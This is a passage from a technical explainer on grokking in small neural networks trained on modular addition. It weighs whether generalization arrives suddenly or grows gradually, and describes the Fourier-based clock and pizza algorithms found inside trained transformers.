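# Is grokking a sudden transition or the gradual growth of a hidden algorithm?

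## What grokking is, and three meanings of "sudden"

Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a neural network has fitted its training data. The network answers every training example correctly early on but fails for a long time on examples outside the training set. Then, with no change to the data or the training procedure, it starts answering those correctly too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*, using small arithmetical tasks. They took the name from a verb in Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*.

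Researchers still disagree about whether the late improvement is an abrupt transition or the visible end of slow growth. Part of the disagreement is over the word "sudden", which people use for at least three different claims. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

### Addition modulo 113

The standard example is modular addition. In the version studied in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), the network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 112 and has to output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 113. For example, 50 and 60 give 110, while 100 and 50 give 37. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs, or about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

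Each number enters the network as a separate symbol, and the encoding doesn't indicate that 5 lies between 4 and 6, or that the symbols are numbers at all. The network is given part of a table and has to fill in the blanks, which Power and colleagues compared to solving a Sudoku.

The network is a one-layer transformer, a very small relative of the networks behind today's language models. For each pair it produces 113 scores, one per possible answer, which are its logits. A standard formula turns the logits $z_0, \dots, z_{112}$ into probabilities:

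$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The cross-entropy loss on a pair is $-\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer $c$. The loss is near zero when $p_c$ is close to 1, and it is $\log 113$, about 4.73, when the network spreads its probability evenly over all 113 answers. Training loss and test loss are the averages over the training pairs and the test pairs. Accuracy is a cruder measure because it is only the fraction of pairs on which the correct answer has the highest logit.

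The margin, which connects accuracy and loss, is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. The network's answer is right when the margin is positive, even if only barely. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) point out in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that a network that has fitted all its training pairs can therefore still have any training loss between zero and that of uniform guessing. If the 112 wrong logits are all equal and the correct one exceeds them by $m$, the loss is $\log(1 + 112e^{-m})$. When $m$ moves from −0.1 to 0.1 on every pair, accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% while the loss falls only from 4.83 to 4.63. If $m$ then grows to 10, the loss falls to about 0.005 while accuracy stays at 100%.

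Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower the training loss. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set for every update, so each of their 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data) is one update. They also applied weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights. At their settings, it multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each update, so a weight changed by nothing else would halve in about 700 updates. Weights stay large only if lowering the training loss keeps pushing them away from zero, so training favours solutions with small weights.

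Very different weights can fit the same training pairs. A memorizing solution gives the right answers on those pairs, roughly as a lookup table would, without a rule that extends to new ones. A generalizing circuit is a part of the network's computation that implements the rule, here addition modulo 113, and so also works on unseen pairs. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of solution by their losses alone. Both have a training loss close to the best possible, but the memorizing one has a much larger test loss. A single set of weights can contain both, each contributing to the logits.

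Nanda and colleagues plot five runs, each from a different random start. In all five, training accuracy quickly reaches 100% while test accuracy stays low. Test accuracy climbs to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs. The plateau is the period between these two rises.

### How the first report made it look

Power and colleagues trained a somewhat larger transformer, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters, on the tables of a dozen operations. In their best-known run, the model trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 updates. They saw very little sign of generalization before 100,000 updates, and test accuracy came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. Test loss rose from about update 100 to update 100,000, so the usual practice of stopping when test loss gets worse would have ended the run long before the model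 generalized.

Power and colleagues left weight decay out of this run to emphasize how late generalization can begin. Most of their other experiments used it, and they found it more effective than nearly anything else at reducing the data a network needs. The delay depends heavily on the size of the training set. For one table, the composition of permutations of five objects, removing one percent of the data raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50% when the training set was around 25 to 30% of the table. The time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 updates. With much larger training sets, the training and test curves ran close together, with hardly any delay between them.

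This looked abrupt because test accuracy stayed at chance after training accuracy had reached its ceiling, then rose to perfect with no outside cause. Power and colleagues wrote that it "suddenly begins to increase from chance level toward perfect generalization".

But that sentence describes the start of the rise as sudden and doesn't specify how long the rise takes. Measured in updates, the climb in the division run took several times as long as everything before it. Similarly, the survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola defines the last phase of grokking by a sudden increase in test accuracy, but its example run plateaus from about epoch 1,000 to epoch 4,000 and finishes climbing by epoch 8,000. Whether a rise of that length is sudden depends on what it is compared with, and few authors state a comparison.

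### Three claims under one word

"Sudden" may mean only that test performance goes from poor to good within a small part of the training run. A test curve can show whether this happened, once we have chosen a performance measure and decided how small that part must be.

People also use "sudden" to mean that nothing relevant to generalization grows inside the network during the plateau, before test performance moves. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2022 proposal by Beren Millidge that training, once the data are fitted, is effectively a random walk among weights that fit equally well, until it happens upon weights that generalize. Bertolotti and Cazzola call this the "stumbling in the dark" hypothesis and report evidence against it from a different task. The test curve is of little use for judging this claim, because the claim is about the inside of the network.

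Physicists use "sudden" to describe a change across training settings, such as the fraction of the table used for training or the strength of the weight decay. Each run tests only one combination of settings. In this sense, the transition is sudden if a sharp boundary separates settings whose networks eventually generalize from settings whose networks never do, and the boundary gets sharper as the problem grows, for instance as the modulus increases from 113 to larger primes.

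Test performance can change quickly even if a generalizing circuit grew steadily throughout the plateau. In a made-up example, the circuit's contribution to the margin on every test pair grows by one unit every 1,000 updates, while interference from a memorizing solution subtracts a fixed amount between 9 and 10 units, depending on the pair. Test accuracy stays at zero until update 9,000, then rises to 100% by update 10,000.

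This case is too simple, because its steadily rising margins would make the test loss fall from the beginning, and anyone watching the loss would see the change coming. In the networks Nanda and colleagues studied, the test loss, like test accuracy, stays flat for most of the plateau, so the all-or-nothing nature of accuracy cannot fully explain the plateau there. If a circuit is growing during that time, something else in the network, presumably the memorizing solution, must be offsetting its effect on unseen pairs. Testing this requires measuring the two contributions separately.

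Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 small networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31 and examined updates 4,500 to 12,000, a window they had fixed before the runs. Throughout the window, every training pair stayed correct and the training loss varied by less than 8%, while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. They also fitted a new output layer to the network's internal features at various moments, using only training pairs. The refitted layer reached 90% test accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did, so the features contained enough information to generalize while the network's own answers on unseen pairs were still poor. Their training rule is unusual because, apart from weight decay, each update has a fixed length however small the gradient is. This keeps the weights moving when ordinary training might slow down. The result therefore shows that a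 network's features can change substantially during a plateau, but not that they do so in every plateau. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) makes a similar point in theory. It treats fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy as distinct events, which can occur at different times for different reasons even when the curves look similar.

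The boundary in the settings is independent of both other claims, because it concerns where runs end rather than how they get there. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) describes a sharp boundary and gradual learning in a single theory. It studies addition of the numbers 0 to 9 in a toy network that represents each number by a trainable vector. The network can generalize when these vectors form evenly spaced points on a line. When the training set is below about 40% of all sums, it usually contains too few constraints to fix that arrangement, and the network does not generalize. Above 40% it usually does. Within a run, however, the theory has the vectors relax gradually towards their final places, as a sum of decaying exponentials, $e^{-\lambda_i t}$. The boundary comes from the slowest relevant rate, which is zero below the critical fraction and positive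 above it.

Power and colleagues found that the time to generalization grows steeply as the amount of training data shrinks. Some networks that seem to lie on the wrong side of a boundary may therefore be there only because training ended before they could generalize.

### The two camps

Nanda and colleagues argue that grokking comes from the "gradual amplification of structured mechanisms encoded in the weights", followed by the removal of memorizing components. They divide training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup, and place the jump in test accuracy during cleanup. They call the jump a sudden transition, and even a phase transition, but argue that the generalizing circuit forms before it, while test accuracy is still on a plateau.

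Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) apply statistical physics in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, treating grokking "as an equilibrium (or Bayesian) phenomenon" driven by the amount of data, the noise or the width of the network. They let noisy training run until the statistics of the weights settle, then ask how the settled state depends on these settings. They compare the transition to what happens when vapour is compressed. At a critical density, droplets appear, and liquid and vapour coexist. Similarly, past a critical point, some neurons take on values that reflect the rule, while the rest still fluctuate around values that do not. With more data, all of them specialize. The transition is first-order, meaning that the new state is already distinct from the old one when the two become equally probable. Time plays no part in this analysis, and Rubin and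 colleagues note that their approximation removes the gap between training and test performance. Their calculation is more about the conditions under which features appear than about why generalization is late.

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, do put the transition in training time. In their simplest model, training moves a single number, the cut-off between two classes of points on a line. Training error reaches zero when the cut-off passes the nearest training example, and test error reaches zero later, when the cut-off passes the edge of the class. They call this a second-order phase transition because test error falls to exactly zero at a definite moment, with a kink in the curve. This doesn't contradict Nanda and colleagues, because the cut-off moves gradually throughout training.

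Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term more strictly in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, requiring more than a steep curve at one problem size. They compare the final states of networks across many moduli and report a boundary at roughly 40% of the table that sharpens as the modulus grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, similarly calls for a quantity that tracks an interpretable mechanism and a test of whether its transition sharpens under controlled changes. It also warns that measures with a pass mark can create artificial jumps.

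The two camps are therefore less opposed than their vocabulary suggests, because slow growth within each run is compatible with a sharp boundary between settings. They would conflict only if the claim were stronger, that a run on the plateau resembles supercooled water, which stays liquid with nothing building up until a chance fluctuation starts the freezing. A first-order transition makes such behavior possible, but the equilibrium calculation by Rubin and colleagues does not establish it.

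The question matters beyond arithmetic because larger AI systems also acquire abilities that seem to appear all at once. If internal structure grows first, measuring it could give warning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take up this hope in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, where they discuss forecasting models' behaviour from how they learn. Nanda and colleagues had to analyse the inner workings of a trained network before they knew what to measure, and they say they still could not predict when the change would come.

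## What training and test curves can and cannot show

### A steady rise that looks like a jump

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, so it can jump while the margins rise at a constant rate. Suppose the mean margin over the test pairs starts at −10 and rises by 1 every 1,000 epochs, and the margins are normally distributed around the mean with a standard deviation of 0.5. At epoch 9,000 the mean is −1, two standard deviations below zero, so only about 2% of the pairs have a positive margin. At epoch 11,000 the mean is 1, and about 98% of the pairs do. The losses below assume that only one wrong answer competes with the correct one.

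| Epoch | Mean margin | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0% | 10.0 |
| 5,000 | −5 | 0% | 5.0 |
| 9,000 | −1 | 2% | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 50% | 0.7 |
| 11,000 | 1 | 98% | 0.3 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 100% | 0.00005 |

Nearly all the improvement in accuracy happened within 2,000 epochs, but the margins rose no faster during those epochs than at any other time. If the mean margin rises by $r$ per epoch and the standard deviation of the margins is $\sigma$, accuracy climbs from 2% to 98% in about $4\sigma/r$ epochs. A steep accuracy curve can therefore mean that the network was learning fast, or only that the test pairs were about equally hard for it. Equal difficulty is plausible in modular addition, where shifting the inputs and the answer turns any pair into any other.

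*From Approximation to Emergence* gives a starker case, in which the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example, but accuracy stays at zero because one wrong answer remains slightly more probable. Meanwhile, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.8.

### What the loss adds

Test loss has no threshold, and in the table it falls from the first epoch. The loss on a pair has no upper limit, so it can exceed the loss of even guessing, $\ln 113$ or about 4.73. For a pair with margin $m$, it lies between $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and $\log(1+112e^{-m})$, depending on how many wrong answers tie for the highest wrong logit. When the network is confidently wrong, with a margin of −10, the loss is between 10 and 14.7, two to three times the loss of even guessing.

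When a network trains on a small table, its test loss can easily climb while its test accuracy stays flat. Nanda and colleagues note that once every training answer is right, the easiest way to lower the training loss further is to scale up the logits. The same scaling raises the loss on unseen pairs that the network gets wrong, but accuracy on unseen pairs is already close to zero and can hardly fall further.

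*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports loss and accuracy for a single run on modular addition, with squared error as the loss. Training accuracy became perfect at about epoch 2,000, when the training loss was still about 0.06. The test loss changed early on, while test accuracy stayed flat. Test accuracy rose around epochs 3,000 to 4,000, when the test loss first fell below 0.06.

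The average loss can also understate how much a network has learned. If a network answers 95% of the test pairs correctly with negligible loss and misses the remaining 5% by a margin of −100, its mean loss is at least 5, which is worse than guessing.

### Axes and averages

Researchers often plot loss on a logarithmic vertical axis because it can fall below one millionth. On this axis, the curve bends even when the margins rise steadily, because the loss is roughly $-m$ when the margin $m$ is well below zero and roughly $e^{-m}$ when it is well above. In the table, the loss falls by a factor of 14 over the first 10,000 epochs and by a factor of about 14,000 over the next 10,000, so the second half looks more than three times as steep as the first.

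A logarithmic time axis has a larger effect. The rise between epochs 9,000 and 11,000 takes up 5% of the width of a linear axis from 0 to 40,000 epochs, but less than 2% of a logarithmic axis from 1 to 40,000. The stretch from epoch 100 to epoch 1,000, when a network might be fitting its training data, expands from about 2% of the width to 22%. The logarithmic axis therefore makes early learning look slower and late learning look more abrupt. In Power and colleagues' run on division, the climb between updates 100,000 and 1,000,000 took 90% of the training, but it covers only a sixth of a logarithmic axis that starts at 1.

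Averaging over runs with different random starts usually blurs a jump. If five runs each jump within 500 epochs, at epochs 6,000, 8,000, 10,000, 12,000 and 14,000, their mean accuracy climbs in steps over more than 8,000 epochs, though no single run does. The same problem affects plots of final accuracy against training set size. Power and colleagues average three runs per point in their plot, so a value near 33% could come from one success and two failures.

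*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) shows that such splits do occur. It compares the length generalization of addition models that differ only in their random start. Their scores form clusters even when measured continuously, by the largest loss on any single token (unit of text) in the answer, so the average score can be one that no model had.

### Grokking with no algorithm to find

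In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) produced the delayed rise in test accuracy with a model so simple that they could solve its training exactly. A "teacher" with fixed random weights $T$ labels each input $x$, a list of random numbers from a bell curve, with the weighted sum $T \cdot x$. A "student" of the same form, with weights $S$, learns by gradient descent on the squared error. Training only has to bring the student's weights closer to the teacher's, so the student has no rule to discover.

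The outcome depends mainly on $\lambda$, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. Along some directions the training inputs happen to vary very little, and the student's error shrinks slowly there. If $\nu_i$ is the variance of the training inputs along direction $i$, and $\eta_0$ is the learning rate, the two losses are approximately

$$L_{\text{train}} \approx \frac{1}{d}\sum_i \nu_i e^{-4\eta_0\nu_i t}, \qquad L_{\text{test}} \approx \frac{1}{d}\sum_i e^{-4\eta_0\nu_i t},$$

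where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Each direction's error decays at the same rate in both sums. The slow directions have a small $\nu_i$, so they hardly count towards the training loss, but they count in full towards the test loss because fresh inputs vary equally in every direction. The test loss therefore falls more slowly at first. Late in training both losses approach the same exponential rate, with the test loss higher by a factor of $1/(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2$. For $\lambda = 0.9$, that factor is about 380.

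Accuracy enters only through a threshold that the researchers choose. Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a small number $\epsilon$, for example 0.001. Accuracy reaches about 95% when the loss falls to $\epsilon/4$. The training loss gets there first, and the test loss gets there after shrinking by the remaining factor, which gives a delay of

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\log\left(1/(1-\sqrt{\lambda})\right)}{2\eta_0(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2}$$

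when $\epsilon$ is very small. The delay grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 1 from below. Above 1 there are fewer examples than dimensions, and without weight decay the test loss levels off at $1-1/\lambda$. The same model thus has smooth learning within each run and a sharp boundary between settings. Simulations with 1,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves with no fitted parameters.

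Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy", because nothing changes in the student when its loss crosses the threshold. Kumar and colleagues raise the same objection to a student–teacher task from earlier work. They plotted one run's accuracy at several thresholds, and it appeared to grok at some but not others, even though its training and test losses tracked each other throughout. They therefore prefer a stricter criterion, in which the test loss itself must stay flat or rise while the training loss falls, and improve only later.

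These results show that a delayed rise in accuracy is not enough evidence of a switch from memorizing to using a rule, but they do not show that modular addition is a case of the same artefact. In the linear model without weight decay, the test loss falls throughout training, at a rate of $4\eta_0$ times the training loss. In the division run, the test loss rose for about 100,000 updates before falling. Modular addition also has no threshold to tune, since the answer is the number with the highest logit.

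Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, tried to put a number on how abrupt the rise is. They fitted training and test accuracy with the same S-shaped curve,

$$A(t) = a\,\mathrm{Erf}\big(s(t-t^*)\big) + b,$$

where $t^*$ is the midpoint of the rise and $s$ its sharpness. Dividing the test value of $s$ by the training value gives a relative sharpness, which answers the question of what the rise is fast compared to. The margin example above has exactly this shape, with $s = r/(\sigma\sqrt{2})$, so even a perfect fit cannot separate the speed of learning from the spread of the margins.

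Miller and colleagues varied the delay in the linear model and in a small network trained to classify strings of bits by whether they contain an even or odd number of ones. They lengthened the network's delay by adding irrelevant random bits to the input. In both settings, the rise was more gradual when the delay was longer relative to the training time. The network result is more reliable, because Miller and colleagues report values of $\lambda$ between 1.003 and 1.1 for the linear model, where the analysis by Levi and colleagues rules out perfect generalization.

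### The same argument about language models

A better-known dispute over metrics concerns abilities that seem to appear abruptly in larger language models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, it gets an answer of $L$ tokens entirely right with probability $p^L$. When $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the score on five-token answers rises from 3% to 59%.

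They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On the longer answers, accuracy rose sharply with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. With more test problems, the smaller models, which had seemed unable to do the tasks, scored slightly above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, one requiring an exact match and the other giving all-or-nothing credit for multiple-choice answers.

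Much of this argument doesn't carry over to modular addition. Each answer is a single token, so errors cannot compound. The test set in the main experiment by Nanda and colleagues contains about 8,900 pairs, enough to detect an accuracy of 0.01%. Most importantly, test loss is a continuous measure, and it also falls sharply after the plateau, eventually to about 0.0000002. Plotting the loss on a logarithmic axis can exaggerate that fall but cannot produce the plateau before it.

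Some changes in language models also remain when researchers use a different metric. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) is the closer comparison with grokking because it examined models during training. It replaced accuracy on a grammar test with the relative probability of the correct sentence in each pair, and the abrupt improvement remained clear. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) likewise found that performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain level, whether measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct choice or squared error. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it remains open which jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

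### Fast learning without a delay

A sharp fall in test loss might still be peculiar to networks that overfit and then recover. Nanda and colleagues tested this by training networks on effectively unlimited fresh examples, so that memorizing them would not help.

In one task, a one-layer transformer added pairs of random five-digit numbers. There are $10^{10}$ such pairs, so the network almost never saw one twice, and its training and test losses coincided. The loss still fell in a series of abrupt drops. Nanda and colleagues plotted the loss for each of the six output tokens separately and found that the drops came as the network learned individual tokens. One drop, around step 270, is invisible in the average loss because it overlaps with the end of an earlier one. Averaging over parts of a task can therefore hide a fast change, just as averaging over runs can.

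In another task, a two-layer transformer read a random sequence in which one stretch occurred twice, and had to predict the repeated part. For example, in the sequence 4 7 1 5 9 2 7 1 5, it should predict 1 after the second 7. The model trained on fresh sequences at every step, and its loss again dropped sharply, with no gap between training and test. Nanda and colleagues attribute the drop to the formation of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

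They then limited the data to 700 examples for five-digit addition and 512 for repeated sequences. The test loss still dropped sharply, but well after the training loss had fallen. On a third task, in which the network had to pick out the one token numbered 10 or higher, the loss also dropped sharply with fresh data, and the drop in test loss was again delayed with 512 examples. In modular addition, the training and test losses also fell sharply together when Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the table.

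Fast learning can therefore happen without delayed generalization. Delayed generalization also seems possible without fast learning, since generalization rose more gradually when the delay was longer in the parity experiment by Miller and colleagues. Why generalization is late and why it is fast need separate explanations, and limited data mainly helps explain why it is late.

Nanda and colleagues call limited data "necessary and sufficient" for grokking on the repeated-sequence and token-picking tasks. That is too strong, because they used weight decay in all these runs, and they found no grokking in modular addition when they trained with neither weight decay nor any other regularization.

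The fresh-data curves also don't show what happens inside the network before each drop. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the parts of a circuit are of little use until the other parts exist, so training at first strengthens each part only slightly. As each part improves, training strengthens the others faster. If so, even a sharp drop in a continuous loss could follow a long period of growth too small to see in the curve.

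## The algorithm found in networks trained on modular addition

To check whether a generalizing circuit grows during the plateau, we need to know what the finished circuit looks like. Nanda and colleagues worked this out by reverse-engineering a fully trained network.

### Addition by rotation

The one-layer transformer takes three symbols as input: $a$, $b$ and an equals sign. It turns each symbol into a vector of 128 numbers, called an embedding. Four attention heads then bring information from $a$ and $b$ to the position of the equals sign. Each head takes a weighted average of information from the two positions, with weights that depend on the inputs. The result goes to 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. A last linear step turns the 512 outputs into 113 logits. Nanda and colleagues trained the whole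 network with AdamW, a standard variant of gradient descent, with weight decay set to 1.

The trained network adds numbers using angles on a circle, although nothing in this design involves circles or angles. It places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/P$, $P$ is the modulus and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. With $k=1$, the numbers go around the circle in order, like the hours on a clock face. With $k=14$, each number is 14 places further round than the one before. Adding modulo $P$ is then the same as adding angles, because a full turn returns to the start.

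The embeddings supply the coordinates of the two points, $(x_a, y_a)$ and $(x_b, y_b)$. Here $x_a$ is $\cos(w_k a)$ and $y_a$ is $\sin(w_k a)$, and likewise for $b$. The attention heads and neurons combine them into the coordinates of the sum, as in the addition formulas of school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = x_a x_b - y_a y_b, \qquad \sin(w_k(a+b)) = y_a x_b + x_a y_b.$$

The last step compares this point with every candidate answer $c$:

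$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

The network can compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ from $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ with a linear step, because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed weights. The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum of the cosines $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over a few frequencies. Each of these cosines reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is the correct answer.

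Take $P=7$, $a=3$ and $b=5$, where the correct answer is 1. At $k=1$, the two numbers sit at about 154° and 257°. Their angles add up to 411°, which is the same direction as 51°, the angle of the number 1. With every weight set to 1, the scores are:

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| $k=2$ | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
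| $k=3$ | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours on the circle score 0.62. Each frequency places different numbers next to the correct answer, so the scores of wrong answers cancel when the frequencies are summed. The correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer grows from 0.38 to 3.5.

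Several frequencies matter even more at $P=113$, where a single frequency separates the correct answer from the highest-scoring wrong answer by only 0.0015. At frequency 14, a wrong answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. There are 56 distinct frequencies, since $k$ and $113-k$ give the same cosine, but the network that Nanda and colleagues examined uses only five, called its key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

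### The evidence from the weights

Nanda and colleagues first noticed periodic patterns throughout the network. A Fourier transform rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the size of each. When they applied it to the embeddings, only six of the 56 frequencies had a noticeable size, and only five of those mattered later in the network. They also transformed the logits over both inputs, and 20 of the 12,769 components stood out. All 20 were products of sines and cosines at these five key frequencies.

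This doesn't show how the network combines the waves, so the researchers examined the last linear step, a table of 113 × 512 weights. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies, reproduce the table with an error below 0.55% of its size. Each direction defines a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, and the algorithm predicts what that sum should be. For example, the sum that feeds $\cos(w_{52}c)$ should be proportional to $\cos(w_{52}(a+b))$, and a single term of that form explains 97.4% of its variance. For the other nine directions, the figure is between 93.2% and 98.2%. A formula with five adjustable coefficients, one per key frequency, explains 95% of the variance in the roughly 1.4 million logits for all input pairs and candidate answers.

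Most neurons also work at a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains over 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. The 44 neurons at frequency 14 contribute only to the frequency-14 waves in the logits.

Some of the multiplication happens in the attention heads. If a head gives weight $\tfrac12+g$ to $a$ and $\tfrac12-g$ to $b$, its output is half the sum of what it reads at the two positions, plus $g$ times the difference. In two of the heads, $g$ is roughly a difference of waves, such as $\cos(w_k a)-\cos(w_k b)$ up to a scale and a shift, at frequency 35 in one head and 52 in the other. Their outputs then contain products like $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$, which the addition formulas need. In the remaining two heads the varying parts cancel, which leaves plain sums of waves at all five key frequencies. The products at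 frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come from the neurons.

A formula can fit a network well without describing what the network depends on. Nanda and colleagues therefore deleted parts of the computation and measured the loss again. When they removed every Fourier component of the logits outside the key frequencies, the loss fell from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $7.2\times10^{-8}$. In a separate test, they removed only the ten directions from the neurons' outputs, and the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly.

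The fall in the loss corresponds to only a small rise in the margin, from about 20 to about 21, if all pairs have the same margin and all wrong logits tie. Still, the network does slightly better without the deleted components, which include everything that does not fit the algorithm's frequencies. In a stricter test, Nanda and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 433 neurons with the fitted polynomials, and the loss rose by only 3%. Keeping only the parts of those polynomials that depend on $a+b$ lowered the loss by 77%.

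They repeated the main checks on four more networks with different random starts. Each had three or four key frequencies, which mostly differed between networks. Removing the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all other frequencies lowered it to about $6\times10^{-8}$.

The remaining 5% of the variance could still come from a second method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) offers some evidence against this from addition modulo 31. It fits the same kind of formula to the logits of several networks and compares the residuals. The residuals have a correlation of 0.235 between networks that differ only in their initial weights. If training reliably produced a second method, the correlation should be higher, although each network could still have peculiarities of its own.

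### Clocks and pizzas

These tests give stronger evidence of what the network computes than of how it computes it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method above the clock algorithm and showed that a similar network can do modular addition in another way. They worked modulo 59 and compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention was constant, so every head always gave $a$ and $b$ equal weight. Constant attention can add the two embeddings but cannot multiply them.

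The constant-attention network starts from the same circles and averages the two points. The average of the horizontal coordinates is

$$\tfrac12\big(\cos(w_k a)+\cos(w_k b)\big) = \cos\!\big(w_k\tfrac{a-b}{2}\big)\cos\!\big(w_k\tfrac{a+b}{2}\big),$$

and the vertical coordinates work the same way, with a sine as the last factor. The average therefore points in the direction $w_k(a+b)/2$, or exactly the opposite way if the first factor is negative. All pairs with the same answer lie along one line through the centre, and a band around that line forms two opposite slices of a pizza. Doubling the angle gives $w_k(a+b)$ and makes the reversal harmless, since twice a half turn is a full turn. ReLU neurons can do the doubling because they can build absolute values, and $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The resulting logit is

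$$\big|\cos\!\big(w_k\tfrac{a-b}{2}\big)\big|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

This is the clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. For $3+5$ modulo 7, the factor is 0.62, 0.22 and 0.90 at the three frequencies. The correct answer scores a total of 1.75 and the best wrong answer 0.22, so the margin is about 1.5, compared with 3.5 for the clock. For $4+4$, which has the same answer, all three factors are 1 and the margin is 3.5, as it was for the clock.

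Averaging works worst for pairs on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the average can't distinguish their different sums. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close.

Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the constant-attention network. When they kept only one circle in its embeddings, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula 75%. With that one circle, the network got 32.8% of all pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$. With six circles, it got every pair right. The ordinary transformer needed only three circles to get every pair right, and its accuracy with a single circle did not depend on $a-b$.

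Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention partway between constant and ordinary. Networks with more variable attention tended to use the clock algorithm instead of the pizza algorithm, and in wider networks this switch required more variable attention. They describe the switch as a phase transition. Networks on both sides of it generalize perfectly, so it isn't evidence about whether a sharp boundary separates settings that generalize from settings that do not.

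Many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained were neither clocks nor pizzas. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that met their criterion for circles. Others had embeddings along a line or a twisted curve in three dimensions, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. The criterion was strict, so some networks that failed it may have had nearly circular embeddings. Even so, training on this task can clearly produce something other than the Fourier algorithm.

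### Inside the neurons

The pizza algorithm also drew attention to a gap in the original analysis. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that Nanda and colleagues described the neurons' inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons compute the outputs from the inputs. Yip and colleagues explained this computation for constant-attention networks.

Before its ReLU, each neuron responds to the averaged point with a wave at one frequency. The wave has its own shift, or phase, $\phi$. In the neuron's weights to the logits, the same frequency appears with a phase of almost exactly $2\phi$. The phases are spread roughly evenly over the neurons, so adding up the neurons' contributions approximates an integral, in the way that adding up thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve:

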